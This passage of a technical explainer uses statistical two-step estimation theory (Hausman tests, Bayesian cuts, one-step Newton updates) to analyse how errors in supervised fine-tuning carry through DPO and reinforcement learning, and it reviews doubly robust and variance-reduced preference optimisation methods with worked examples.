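More data makes the condition stricter. With 100 times as many observations from each source, both variances fall by a factor of 100 and the tolerable bias drops to 0.22, while the actual bias stays the same. Pooling with a slightly biased source is therefore most useful when data are scarce.

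The analyst could do better by counting the bias as part of the second source's error and giving that source the weight $v_P/(v_P+v_D+b^2)$. Pooling would then never increase the mean squared error. At a bias of 3, the weight would be 29% and the mean squared error 2.86, still below 4. But the analyst would need to know $b$, and the only evidence about it is the difference between the two estimates, which is noisy.

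### Testing for misspecification

The economist Jerry Hausman turned that difference into a general test in *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (1976; journal version 1978). The test compares two estimators of the same parameter. One is efficient if the model is correct but biased if it is wrong, while the other is less precise but unbiased either way. If the model is correct, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

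To judge whether the difference between two estimates is too large to be due to chance, we need its variance. Hausman showed that, even though the estimators share some data, this variance equals the robust estimator's variance minus the efficient one's. The reason is that an efficient estimator must be uncorrelated with its difference from any other unbiased estimator. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of that difference would produce an unbiased estimator with lower variance than the efficient one, which is impossible. In the pooling example, the variance of the difference between the trusted and pooled estimates is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2.

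Hausman first applied his test to the wage records of 629 male high school graduates over six years. The efficient estimator assumed that personal traits missing from the data, such as what he called "spunk", were unrelated to the recorded explanatory variables. The robust estimator gave each man his own constant, which absorbs any such trait. Their estimates of the effects of unemployment, self-employment and region differed widely, and the test decisively rejected the efficient model. Hausman also proposed a test for systems of several equations. If one equation in such a system is misspecified, joint estimation gives wrong estimates for every equation, while estimating each equation separately limits the error to the misspecified one.

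Failing to detect bias with a test is only weak evidence that pooling is safe. The threshold above equals one standard deviation of the difference between the two sources' estimates. If the bias is exactly that size, 2.24 in the example, a test at the usual 5% level detects it only about 17% of the time. The bias would have to be about 6.3 for the test to detect it 80% of the time, and at that size the pooled estimate's mean squared error is more than six times that of the trusted source. Similarly, Sueishi (2023) proves that a broad class of specification tests cannot determine whether the efficient estimator is biased when the misspecification is about as small as the sampling error.

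Using the same data to choose an estimator with the test and then to compute the estimates is also a problem, because the final standard errors do not account for the selection. Hausman considered averaging the two estimators instead, but the best weight depends on unknown quantities, as it does above. He advised publishing both estimates with their variances and letting readers apply their own weights.

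### Cutting feedback between modules

Some statisticians treat a large model as a set of modules, each with its own data. They decide in advance which modules to trust and prevent suspect modules from influencing trusted ones. Their work is mostly Bayesian, meaning that it uses the data to update a prior distribution over the possible parameter values to a posterior distribution.

Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, gives a precise definition of such a block, called a cut. With $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the data of the two stages, the full posterior is

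$$p(\alpha,\theta \mid D_1,D_2) = p(\theta \mid \alpha, D_2)\;p(\alpha \mid D_1,D_2),$$

and the cut distribution replaces the last factor:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\alpha,\theta) = p(\theta \mid \alpha, D_2)\;p(\alpha \mid D_1).$$

Only the first dataset now informs α. The cut distribution still carries the uncertainty about α into the second stage, unlike an ordinary two-step estimate. An analyst can approximate the cut distribution by drawing many values of α from the first-stage posterior, fitting the second stage once for each value, and pooling the results.

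Plummer's example relates infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) to cervical cancer in 13 countries. The first module estimates each country's infection rate from a survey. The second makes the speculative assumption that the logarithm of cancer incidence rises linearly with that rate. In the full model, the cancer data shift the estimated infection rates towards values that fit the line, and the full and cut distributions for the slope barely overlap. In the cut model, about 98% of the uncertainty about the slope comes from uncertainty about the infection rates, so a plug-in estimate that treats those rates as known would look far too precise.

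In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing between full and cut models by how well each predicts the data. In one test, they generated 100 observations from a trusted source with a true mean of 0 and 1,000 from a source with a bias of 1. The model included a parameter for the bias, but its prior was too optimistic, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. In the full model, the bias parameter therefore absorbed only part of the discrepancy between the sources, and the rest shifted the estimate of the trusted mean. That estimate works out at about 0.52, more than seven posterior standard deviations from the true value.

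Jacob and colleagues scored each approach by the total log-probability it assigned to the trusted observations, so higher is better. The trusted module alone scored −144.5, and the prior, which used no data, scored −151.4. The full model added 1,000 observations and scored −165.0, worse than both.

For the biased data the order was reversed, with −1,423.2 for the full model and −1,443.4 for the cut. The HPV example had the same pattern, with the full model predicting cancer cases better and the survey results worse. This is expected, because a joint fit can adjust α to suit the second dataset and a cut cannot. The joint fit may therefore be preferable for predicting more data like the second set, even when it gets α wrong. The cut is safer when α must keep its first-stage meaning, such as an infection rate.

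A cut can also make the second-stage estimate more accurate. In another simulation, a treatment had no effect on the outcome, but the outcome model was misspecified. The first stage estimated each person's propensity score. When it used only the treatment data, the estimated treatment effect was close to zero. The full model also used the outcomes to estimate the scores, and its estimated effect was below zero.

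Some options fall between joint and two-step estimation. Jacob and colleagues discuss multiplying each module's log-likelihood by a weight that reflects how much the analyst trusts that module. Apart from the prior, the result has the same form as a weighted sum of two training losses.

### From two steps to joint estimation in a single update

If the joint model is trustworthy and only the computation is hard, an analyst can start from a two-step estimate and improve it. Write η for all the parameters together, $\bar\eta$ for the starting estimate, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the joint log-likelihood ℓ at that point. One step of Newton's method gives

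$$\tilde\eta = \bar\eta - H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\bar\eta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the joint likelihood rises, and H measures how quickly the slope flattens. Newey and McFadden prove that this one step is enough to reach the large-sample variance of full maximum likelihood if the starting estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Lecture notes by Wellner give a weaker condition, that the error shrinks faster than $1/n^{1/4}$. The step works because the log-likelihood is almost a parabola near its peak, and Newton's method finds the top of a parabola in one step.

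For example, two surveys measure the same log-odds, and 80 of 100 people answer yes in the first and 70 of 100 in the second. The first survey alone gives an estimate of log 4, or 1.386. At that value the gradient of the joint log-likelihood is 150 − 160 = −10 and the second derivative is −32, so one Newton step changes the estimate by −10/32, to 1.074. The exact joint estimate is log 3, or 1.099, so the first step covers most of the distance. A second step gives 1.0985, which differs from the exact value only in the fourth decimal place.

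The method also works after stochastic gradient descent, a common optimisation algorithm in machine learning that updates the parameters using a few observations at a time. The resulting estimate is usually not efficient, but Brouste (2023), in *One-step corrected projected stochastic gradient descent for statistical estimation*, makes it efficient by adding one such correction at the end. However, the matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it becomes impractical in very large models.

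A one-step update saves computation but does not protect against misspecification, because it moves towards the joint estimate whether or not the joint model is correct. In the stiffening-spring example, the log-likelihood is exactly a parabola, so a single step from the two-step estimates would give the joint estimates and bring back the 0.05-gram error in α.

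## How does an error in supervised fine-tuning reach the final policy?

DPO starts from the SFT model's weights and uses that model as its reference policy. The SFT model also often generates the responses that judges compare. An error in SFT can reach the final policy through any of these three paths. Only the reference policy appears in the DPO loss, so its effect has an exact formula, at least for a policy that can take any form.

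### The reference policy in the DPO loss

In the running example, let α be the log-odds of A over B under the reference policy, and θ the log-odds under the policy that DPO trains. Let z be 1 if A wins a comparison and 0 if B wins. The derivative of the loss for that comparison is

$$g = \beta\big[\sigma(\beta(\theta-\alpha)) - z\big].$$

The average of g is zero when $\sigma(\beta(\theta-\alpha))$ equals the share of comparisons that A won. Solving for θ gives

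$$\hat\theta = \hat\alpha + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\text{wins of A}}{\text{wins of B}}.$$

The logarithm is the estimated reward difference, so this is the log-odds relation for the penalised objective, with estimates in place of the true values. An error in $\hat\alpha$ moves $\hat\theta$ by the same amount. The two-step formula gives the same result. If $s$ is A's chance of winning, the average derivative of $g$ is $\beta^2 s(1-s)$ with respect to $\theta$ and $-\beta^2 s(1-s)$ with respect to $\alpha$, so the multiplier on the first-stage error is 1. More comparisons make the reward term more accurate, but they do not change $\hat\alpha$, because DPO holds it fixed.

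Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the same relation in terms of odds. The final odds are the reference odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. In the example with β = 1, the demonstrations favour A by 4 to 1 and the judges favour A by 3 to 1, so the final policy favours A by 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of 0.923. In log-odds, this is 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485.

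Now suppose that 0.8 was the right probability for A but SFT learned 0.7. The reference odds are then 7 to 3, the final odds are 7 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.875. The odds of B are 1.71 times too high after SFT and still 1.71 times too high after DPO. How much this matters in terms of probability depends on β and on how strongly the judges agree:

| Share of comparisons that A wins | β = 1, reference 0.8 | β = 1, reference 0.7 | β = 0.1, reference 0.8 | β = 0.1, reference 0.7 |
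|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 60% | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| 75% | 0.923 | 0.875 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

If the judges are evenly split, the final policy equals the reference policy for any β. If a clear majority prefers one response, a small β makes the reward term so large that the reference policy's error hardly affects the probabilities. But a small β also magnifies noise in the comparisons.

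In the variance formula, the comparisons contribute $1/(n\beta^2 s(1-s))$, which is 0.133 for 40 comparisons at β = 1, and the demonstrations contribute 0.0625. The total is 0.196, which gives a 95% interval for the probability of A from 0.83 to 0.97. Treating the reference as exact would narrow the interval to 0.85 to 0.96. With unlimited comparisons, the variance would still be 0.0625. At β = 0.1, however, the comparisons contribute 13.3, and the sampling error in the reference is negligible relative to that.

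If the developer has only the comparisons and fits the reference to the winning responses, the reference odds are 3 to 1. DPO multiplies them by the same 3 to 1, which gives 9 to 1. Sampling error in the 40 votes shifts both factors in the same direction, so the covariance term in the two-step formula is positive. The variance is 0.533, twice what it would be if the reference came from 40 separate votes.

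### What counts as an error in the reference

Unlike the laboratory scale's offset, a reference policy has no true value that a better calibration could approach, because the developer chooses it. Calling 0.7 an error makes sense only if the goal is the experts' own policy adjusted for the judges' preferences. A developer who wants the model to give the higher-reward response every time would consider 0.8 too low as well. The formula shows how much the result changes when the reference changes, but how much of that change is an error depends on the target.

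Developers can also use a reference model from outside their own SFT, but a strong reference helps only if it suits the model being trained. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. Mistral-7B did best with a stronger model from the Mistral family as its reference, and Tulu-2-7B did best with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. DPO did not improve Tulu-2-7B when the stronger Mistral model was the reference.

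The best β also depended on the reference. It was 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was the model's own SFT version, and higher with a stronger, suitable reference. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which makes sense when the reference is good. A developer who tunes β on test results therefore partly compensates for a poor reference. The two-step formula leaves this out because it treats β as a constant.

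The variance formula applies less well to real SFT than the pass-through result does, because it assumes many demonstrations of the same choice, such as the 100 for A and B. A real SFT dataset usually has one response per prompt, and the model's log-odds for any given pair come mostly from what it learned on other prompts. The error in those log-odds depends on how the network generalises, so the number of demonstrations is not enough to predict it.

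### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The one-for-one result also assumes that training can adjust the log-odds of every pair of responses separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out what DPO estimates in that case in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Every policy implies a reward for each response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If no available policy implies the true rewards, DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best predict the votes, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. The learned policy therefore depends on the mix of comparisons, even with unlimited data.

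Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. A single parameter θ controls the policy, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Raising the probability of the best response lowers the probability of the runner-up relative to that of the worst. Nearly all the comparisons are between the runner-up and the worst response.

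With β = 10, for instance, DPO fits those comparisons by setting θ to about 0.1. The runner-up's probability rises to 0.367 and the best response's falls to 0.301. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.97, although every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model and the reference has no flaw. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards with the same penalty would instead set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 2.02. DPO would also make θ negative if the data contained equally many comparisons of all three pairs.

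In such a model, a reference error no longer carries over to the final policy one for one. Training has to spread its corrections across whatever the parameters can change, and how it spreads them depends on which pairs the judges saw. Liu and colleagues conclude from the theory so far that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well, while a separate reward model can be better when misspecification is the main concern.

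Early stopping also makes the exact formula inaccurate, but for a simpler reason. DPO normally starts at the reference, where θ − α is zero, and in the A and B example each update depends only on that difference. If training stops when θ has moved half the distance, the final probability of A is 0.874 with the correct reference and 0.802 with the reference that learned 0.7. θ still contains the full reference error, but only half of the reward term has been added to outweigh it.

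### How often the reference outweighs the judges

Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Several well-known open models trained on preferences did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B both scored 42% on one dataset. According to the odds formula, perfect optimisation would have brought both to about 99% at a typical β.

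Chen and colleagues trace much of this gap to the reference model, because DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the reference had wrong. The loss function explains why. If the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the preferred one, and β is 0.1, the loss for that pair starts at 0.693 and has to fall to 0.007 before the policy ranks the preferred response higher. The gradient for the pair almost vanishes long before then.

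These rankings are a poor measure of quality, though, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend them as one. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, and judges often prefer the longer response. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the two models' figures rose to 54% and 53%, which still leaves a large gap.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two terms of the log-odds formula for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. For 45.5% of the preference pairs, the reward term was too small to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The reward term averaged 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69.

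The average looks too low. At β = 0.1 it implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means the preferred response wins 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were therefore probably on a different scale from the one in the formula. But rescaling them would not change the result much. If the reference log-odds are roughly normally distributed, a reward difference that gives the preferred response a 75% chance of winning would still leave the rejected response ahead in more than a third of the pairs.

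DPO and penalised reinforcement learning have the same solution when each pair has many votes and the policy is flexible, whichever response comes out ahead, as in the A and B example. They diverge when each pair has a single vote, as in most real datasets, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the log-odds grow without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have the same objective only where the reward term is large enough to put the preferred response ahead, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports.

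Yang and colleagues also damaged the reference model on purpose. They set aside 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference data and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses in that portion. They then used the fine-tuned model as both the reference and the starting point for DPO on the remaining pairs, whose labels they left intact. They tested their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), in the same way. CPO adds a margin to the DPO loss that is meant to compensate for a bad reference. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against a fixed competitor's.

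| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs where the reward term is too small | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

DPO's scores are low, but they don't fall steadily as the damage increases. There is no DPO run with an intact reference and the same judge. DPO scored 25.09% in the main experiment, but with an older judge model that is no longer available. CPO scored 33.97% with an intact reference and the same judge, so the mildest damage lowered its score by about six points.

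The damaged model supplied both the reference and the starting weights, and a larger damaged portion left fewer pairs for preference training. The experiment is good evidence that bad SFT lowers the final result, but it can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the weights.

### Starting weights and the length of fine-tuning

Starting weights matter because training after SFT does not always reach the best available policy. It takes a limited number of steps from the SFT weights, and in reinforcement learning the model learns only from responses it generates itself. The clearest experiments on how starting weights affect the final policy use reinforcement learning with correctness checks instead of DPO.

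Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In a second test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which separates arithmetic skill from habits specific to the training game. For an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the new rules rose until around checkpoint 140 of SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the old rules kept improving. The loss on held-out games with the old rules also kept falling, so the usual signs of overfitting were absent.

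They then started reinforcement learning from many SFT checkpoints. This restored some of the lost ability, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training games. Reinforcement learning works by comparing successes with failures, so there is little to learn from when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

Even within that range, the result rarely beat the best early SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned two Qwen models on a public set of reasoning examples and then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The scores below are averages over six tests outside mathematics.

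| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 46.36 | 41.98 | 43.57 |

Reinforcement learning recovered about 85% of the loss in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one. The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning because Jin and colleagues chose the best SFT checkpoint by its scores on these same tests. This favours a checkpoint whose scores were partly due to luck, and a developer who looked only at the training task would not have found it.

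Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied the question on a larger scale at Meta in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, scores after SFT kept rising through four passes over the data, but final scores, after reinforcement learning, stopped improving after two. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the scores after SFT but lowered the final scores. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

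For the same amount of computation, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Repetition did damage only when training continued much longer.

In the two-step formula, a more accurate first stage never makes the second stage worse. These results don't contradict the formula, because an SFT score measures how often the model's answers are right at the end of SFT, not accuracy in the formula's sense. Reinforcement learning depends on which answers the model can still produce.

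Kang and colleagues looked for measures that predict the final score better than the ordinary SFT score does. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which eventually rises when SFT runs too long. Another is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. Across runs on the same dataset, the ordinary SFT score had a rank correlation with the final score of 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral. For pass@64, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.92, and held-out loss did about as well. They tested only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm, and they leave open whether DPO behaves the same way.

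### Fine-tuning data and the final result

The choice of demonstrations can mislead a developer in the same way. When Kang and colleagues trained only on the shortest worked solutions, scores after SFT improved faster than with random ones, but scores after reinforcement learning were clearly lower. Short solutions resemble what the model would write anyway, so it learns them quickly and gains little that reinforcement learning can use later. Pass@64 also ranked datasets well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the final score, against about 0.7 for the SFT score. Held-out loss can't be used to rank datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples.

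*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes which demonstrations the model continues to learn from. The method is based on the fact that reinforcement learning can only reinforce a correct answer that appears among the model's attempts. An answer with a probability of 5% appears at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.1% appears only 1.6% of the time. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of demonstrations that the model already reproduces easily, which can lower the probability of other useful answers.

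TailSFT records the loss of every demonstration under the initial model. In each batch, it skips the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most since the start. Malladi and colleagues compared it with ordinary SFT on Olmo 3 7B in 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. Pass@16 rose in 15 of them, while single-attempt accuracy rose in some and fell in others.

Five of these combinations went on to reinforcement learning, with identical settings for both kinds of SFT. TailSFT led to higher final single-attempt accuracy in all five, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the programming task with the largest gain, the TailSFT model scored 51.4% before reinforcement learning, compared with 53.0% for the other model, and 73.5% afterward, compared with 69.6%. A developer who chose the model with the higher score after SFT would have ended up with the less accurate one.

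Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found a more extreme reversal with logic puzzles. They trained models with many versions of the SFT loss and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version with the best score after SFT had the worst after reinforcement learning. That version trained the model only on tokens to which it already gave a high probability.

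The paper's method, PEAR, weights each token in a demonstration by how likely the model in training would be to continue as the demonstration does, relative to the model that wrote it. Tokens that lead into reasoning the model would almost never follow get little weight, because the model will rarely revisit that reasoning during reinforcement learning. On the puzzles, PEAR raised the final accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 13.1% to 38.3%.

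TailSFT concentrates on demonstrations that the model has been slow to learn, while PEAR reduces the weight of those that the model would be unlikely to write, so the two methods partly conflict. Both still beat ordinary SFT after reinforcement learning, which supports judging SFT by its effect on the next stage but doesn't settle which demonstrations a developer should favour.

### The responses that judges compare

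When the SFT model writes the candidates, it also determines how much a developer can learn from the judges' votes. Suppose the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference in the A and B example. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the two responses differ only 32% of the time, so it takes about 125 pairs to get 40 useful comparisons. If SFT had made the model overconfident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, 125 pairs would give only two or three. The developer would then have a much noisier estimate of the reward difference, in addition to the error in the reference.

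A response that the SFT model almost never writes may not appear in the data. If a third response had a probability of 0.001, it would have about an 8% chance of appearing in 40 pairs. If it doesn't appear, the votes contain no information about it, however good it is.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, derive a general limit on how fast a policy can improve from preference comparisons. They describe each response by a set of features and use a number C to measure how poorly the initial policy covers the features that matter under the best policy. C is 1 if the two policies are identical, and it can grow exponentially with the distance between them. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns from n comparisons of the initial policy's responses can reduce the divergence from the best policy faster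 than C/n. A developer therefore needs roughly C/ε² comparisons to get the parameters within ε of their best values. If another model wrote the responses, as in much of Olmo 3's preference data, C depends on that model's coverage instead.

Collecting comparisons in rounds avoids this limit. After each round, the updated policy writes the next batch of responses. This policy is closer to the best one, so its responses cover the relevant features better and the comparisons are more informative. Kim and colleagues show that if each batch is large enough, roughly in proportion to C, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, for a total of about C log(1/ε) comparisons. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 takes 4.6C comparisons instead of 10,000C.

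The proof assumes a simple class of policies and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the lower bound comes from a deliberately difficult case. But DPO with fresh responses also did better than DPO on a fixed dataset in experiments on practical alignment tasks, and it improved steadily from round to round.

Collecting fresh responses doesn't correct errors in the reference model. In the procedure that Kim and colleagues analyse, the policy that generates the responses changes every round, but the best policy is still defined relative to the original SFT model. An error in that model's log-odds therefore reaches the final policy in full, even when the rewards can be inferred perfectly from the comparisons.

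## Can the second stage be made less sensitive to first-stage error?

DPO passes any error in the reference policy's log-odds on to the final policy in full, and more comparisons don't change that. Some researchers have altered the loss so that first-stage errors partly cancel. Others have altered the reference policy or how strongly training keeps the final policy close to it. Changing either is simpler, but it often changes the second stage's target without reducing the error.

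### Doubly robust estimates

An estimator is doubly robust if it uses two first-stage models and converges to the correct value when either model is correct. The idea comes from research on missing data and treatment effects. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference data in a method called doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO). Its two models are a preference model, which predicts the chance that one response beats another, and the reference policy, which is used here to describe the model that generated the responses in the dataset.

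In the A and B example, judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and choose at random between identical responses. If the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8, a policy that always answers A would beat it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55.

The developer could use the preference model to predict the votes. If the model wrongly gives A a 60% chance of beating B, the estimate is 0.52. Alternatively, she could reweight the real votes, counting each response in proportion to w, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. If she wrongly believes that the reference gave A with probability 0.7, the estimate is 0.629.

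DRPO starts from the prediction and uses the reweighted votes only to correct it. For a comparison of $y_1$ with $y_2$, let z be 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p$ be the predicted chance that it would win. The correction is the average over all comparisons of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big]\,\big[z-\hat p(y_1,y_2)\big].$$

| Estimate (true value 0.55) | Reference taken as 0.8 (right) | Reference taken as 0.7 (wrong) |
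|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone, model at 60% (wrong) | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Reweighted votes alone | 0.550 | 0.629 |
| Doubly robust, model at 60% (wrong) | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Doubly robust, model at 75% (right) | 0.550 | 0.550 |

If the preference model is right, its mistakes average zero, so the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the correction adds back exactly what the model missed. When both are wrong, the remaining error is the product of the two errors. With an error of 0.03 in the model and 0.14 in the weights, that product is about 0.004.

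The estimator is also orthogonal, because small errors affect it only through their product. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) describes the general method, in which a correction term cancels the leading effect of first-stage error on a loss. Orthogonality alone covers only small errors, whereas a doubly robust estimator tolerates one badly wrong model. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves both properties for a single loss in sequential decision problems, where the remaining error depends only on products of errors.

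### From the estimate to a trained policy

DRPO trains the policy to maximise its estimated chance of beating the reference, minus the usual penalty for moving away from it. Xu and colleagues derive upper bounds on how much reward the result loses compared with the best policy. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ be the relative error in the reference probabilities, $\varepsilon_r$ the error in the reward model, and v the complexity of the set of available policies. Without constants and smaller terms, the bounds are

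$$\text{DRPO:}\;\; \beta+\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{n}}+\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}\,\varepsilon_r, \qquad \text{DPO:}\;\; e^{-c/\beta}+\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{n}}+\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}.$$

Reinforcement learning on a reward model has the same bound as DRPO, except that the last term is $\varepsilon_r$ alone. In the bound for DPO, β doesn't multiply the reference error, so lowering β leaves that term unchanged. These bounds describe the worst case, but by the exact formula given earlier, a small β makes the reference error almost harmless when a clear majority of judges prefers A.

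DRPO's weights can make its estimate unreliable. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens in a response 5% more likely, the response gets a weight of about 17,000, so a few votes can dominate the estimate. Xu and colleagues cap the weights to prevent this, but the cap reintroduces some bias. Their guarantee for the trained policy also requires β to shrink towards zero, because a fixed penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the reference whether or not the reference is good.

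They first tested the estimate on generated film reviews, where they could compute the true value. A DPO-trained model beat its SFT model 68.1% of the time. They then replaced the preference model with random numbers, or the reference with a model that had not gone through SFT, or both. The error became small with a moderately large sample when they replaced only one component, but barely fell after 800 comparisons when they replaced both.

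The results for trained policies are more mixed. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human judgements of summaries, an automatic judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven other preference methods in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases. The reference for this test was a public SFT model trained on a filtered version of the data. On HH, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, DRPO only matched DPO when it used a Bradley-Terry preference model, but did better with a more general preference model.

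### Variance-reduced preference optimisation

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the ordinary preference loss and add two terms to it. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first fits an auxiliary preference model that is more flexible than the one inside the loss. Let $\ell(y_j, z_j)$ be the ordinary loss for a pair of responses $y_j$ with vote $z_j$. Let $\bar\ell(y_j)$ be the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the pair, averaged over the two possible votes. VRPO minimises

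$$\tilde L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(y_j,z_j)-\bar\ell(y_j)+\mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\bar\ell(y^*)\Big].$$

The last term is the predicted loss for new pairs sampled from the reference policy, which need no human votes. If the reference policy also generated the original pairs, the two added terms cancel on average, however bad the auxiliary model is. If the auxiliary model is right, the first two terms cancel on average instead. The remaining term then has its minimum at the correct parameters, even if the new pairs come from the wrong model.

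The second half of that argument works only if some available policy implies the true rewards. Otherwise, the best fit depends on which pairs are in the data, as in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, and pairs from the wrong model change that fit. Ye and colleagues accordingly prove double robustness only for a correctly specified model, and call it a by-product of their method, whose main purpose is to reduce variance.

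For a known reference policy, they split the difference between the variance of the ordinary estimate $\hat\theta$ and that of the new estimate $\tilde\theta$ into three terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)-\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta)=\frac{1}{n}A^{-1}HA^{-1}+O\!\left(\frac{d^{3/2}}{n^{3/2}\lambda^2}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{\lVert \hat p-p^*\rVert^2}{n\lambda^2}\right).$$

The first term is the gain. A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, up to sign, and H measures how much the average gradient varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. The ordinary estimate depends on which pairs are in the dataset, and VRPO removes this noise by averaging over many new pairs. The second term is an approximation error that grows with the number of parameters d and shrinks with n. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A. The third term is the error caused by an inaccurate auxiliary model, whose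 predictions $\hat p$ differ from the true probabilities $p^*$.

The gain is zero if the reference policy always gives the same response, since all pairs are then identical. It is also zero if the preference model inside the loss is correct, because the average gradient at the solution is then zero for every pair. VRPO therefore gains nothing in the A and B example. The theorem is also a weak guide to large models, because the bound on the second term is small only when n is very large compared with d, whereas a language model can have billions of parameters and be trained on only thousands of comparisons.

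In the two-step variance formula, VRPO reduces Ω, the noise from the comparisons, but not C, which carries first-stage error into the result. In VRPO's version of the DPO loss, the reference policy still appears inside $\ell$ as the policy that DPO pulls towards. Even with a perfect auxiliary model and unlimited comparisons, a reference that learned 0.7 instead of 0.8 would lead to final odds of 7 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. VRPO's double robustness protects against being wrong about where the responses came from, but not against a badly trained reference.

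*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proposes an orthogonal method that has the same limit. The method takes the reference policy as given, because that policy is part of the definition of the best policy. It drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and instead estimates from the data how reward differences translate into votes. Because it is orthogonal, errors in that estimate affect the result only through their squares.

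Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on HH with a reference model that they had fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected responses to resemble the source of the data. GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on how random the sampling was. VRPO used the hinge loss instead of DPO's usual loss, but DPO with the hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the loss doesn't explain the gain. Against the best competitor, a DPO variant designed for mislabelled votes, VRPO won 53% to 64% of the time.

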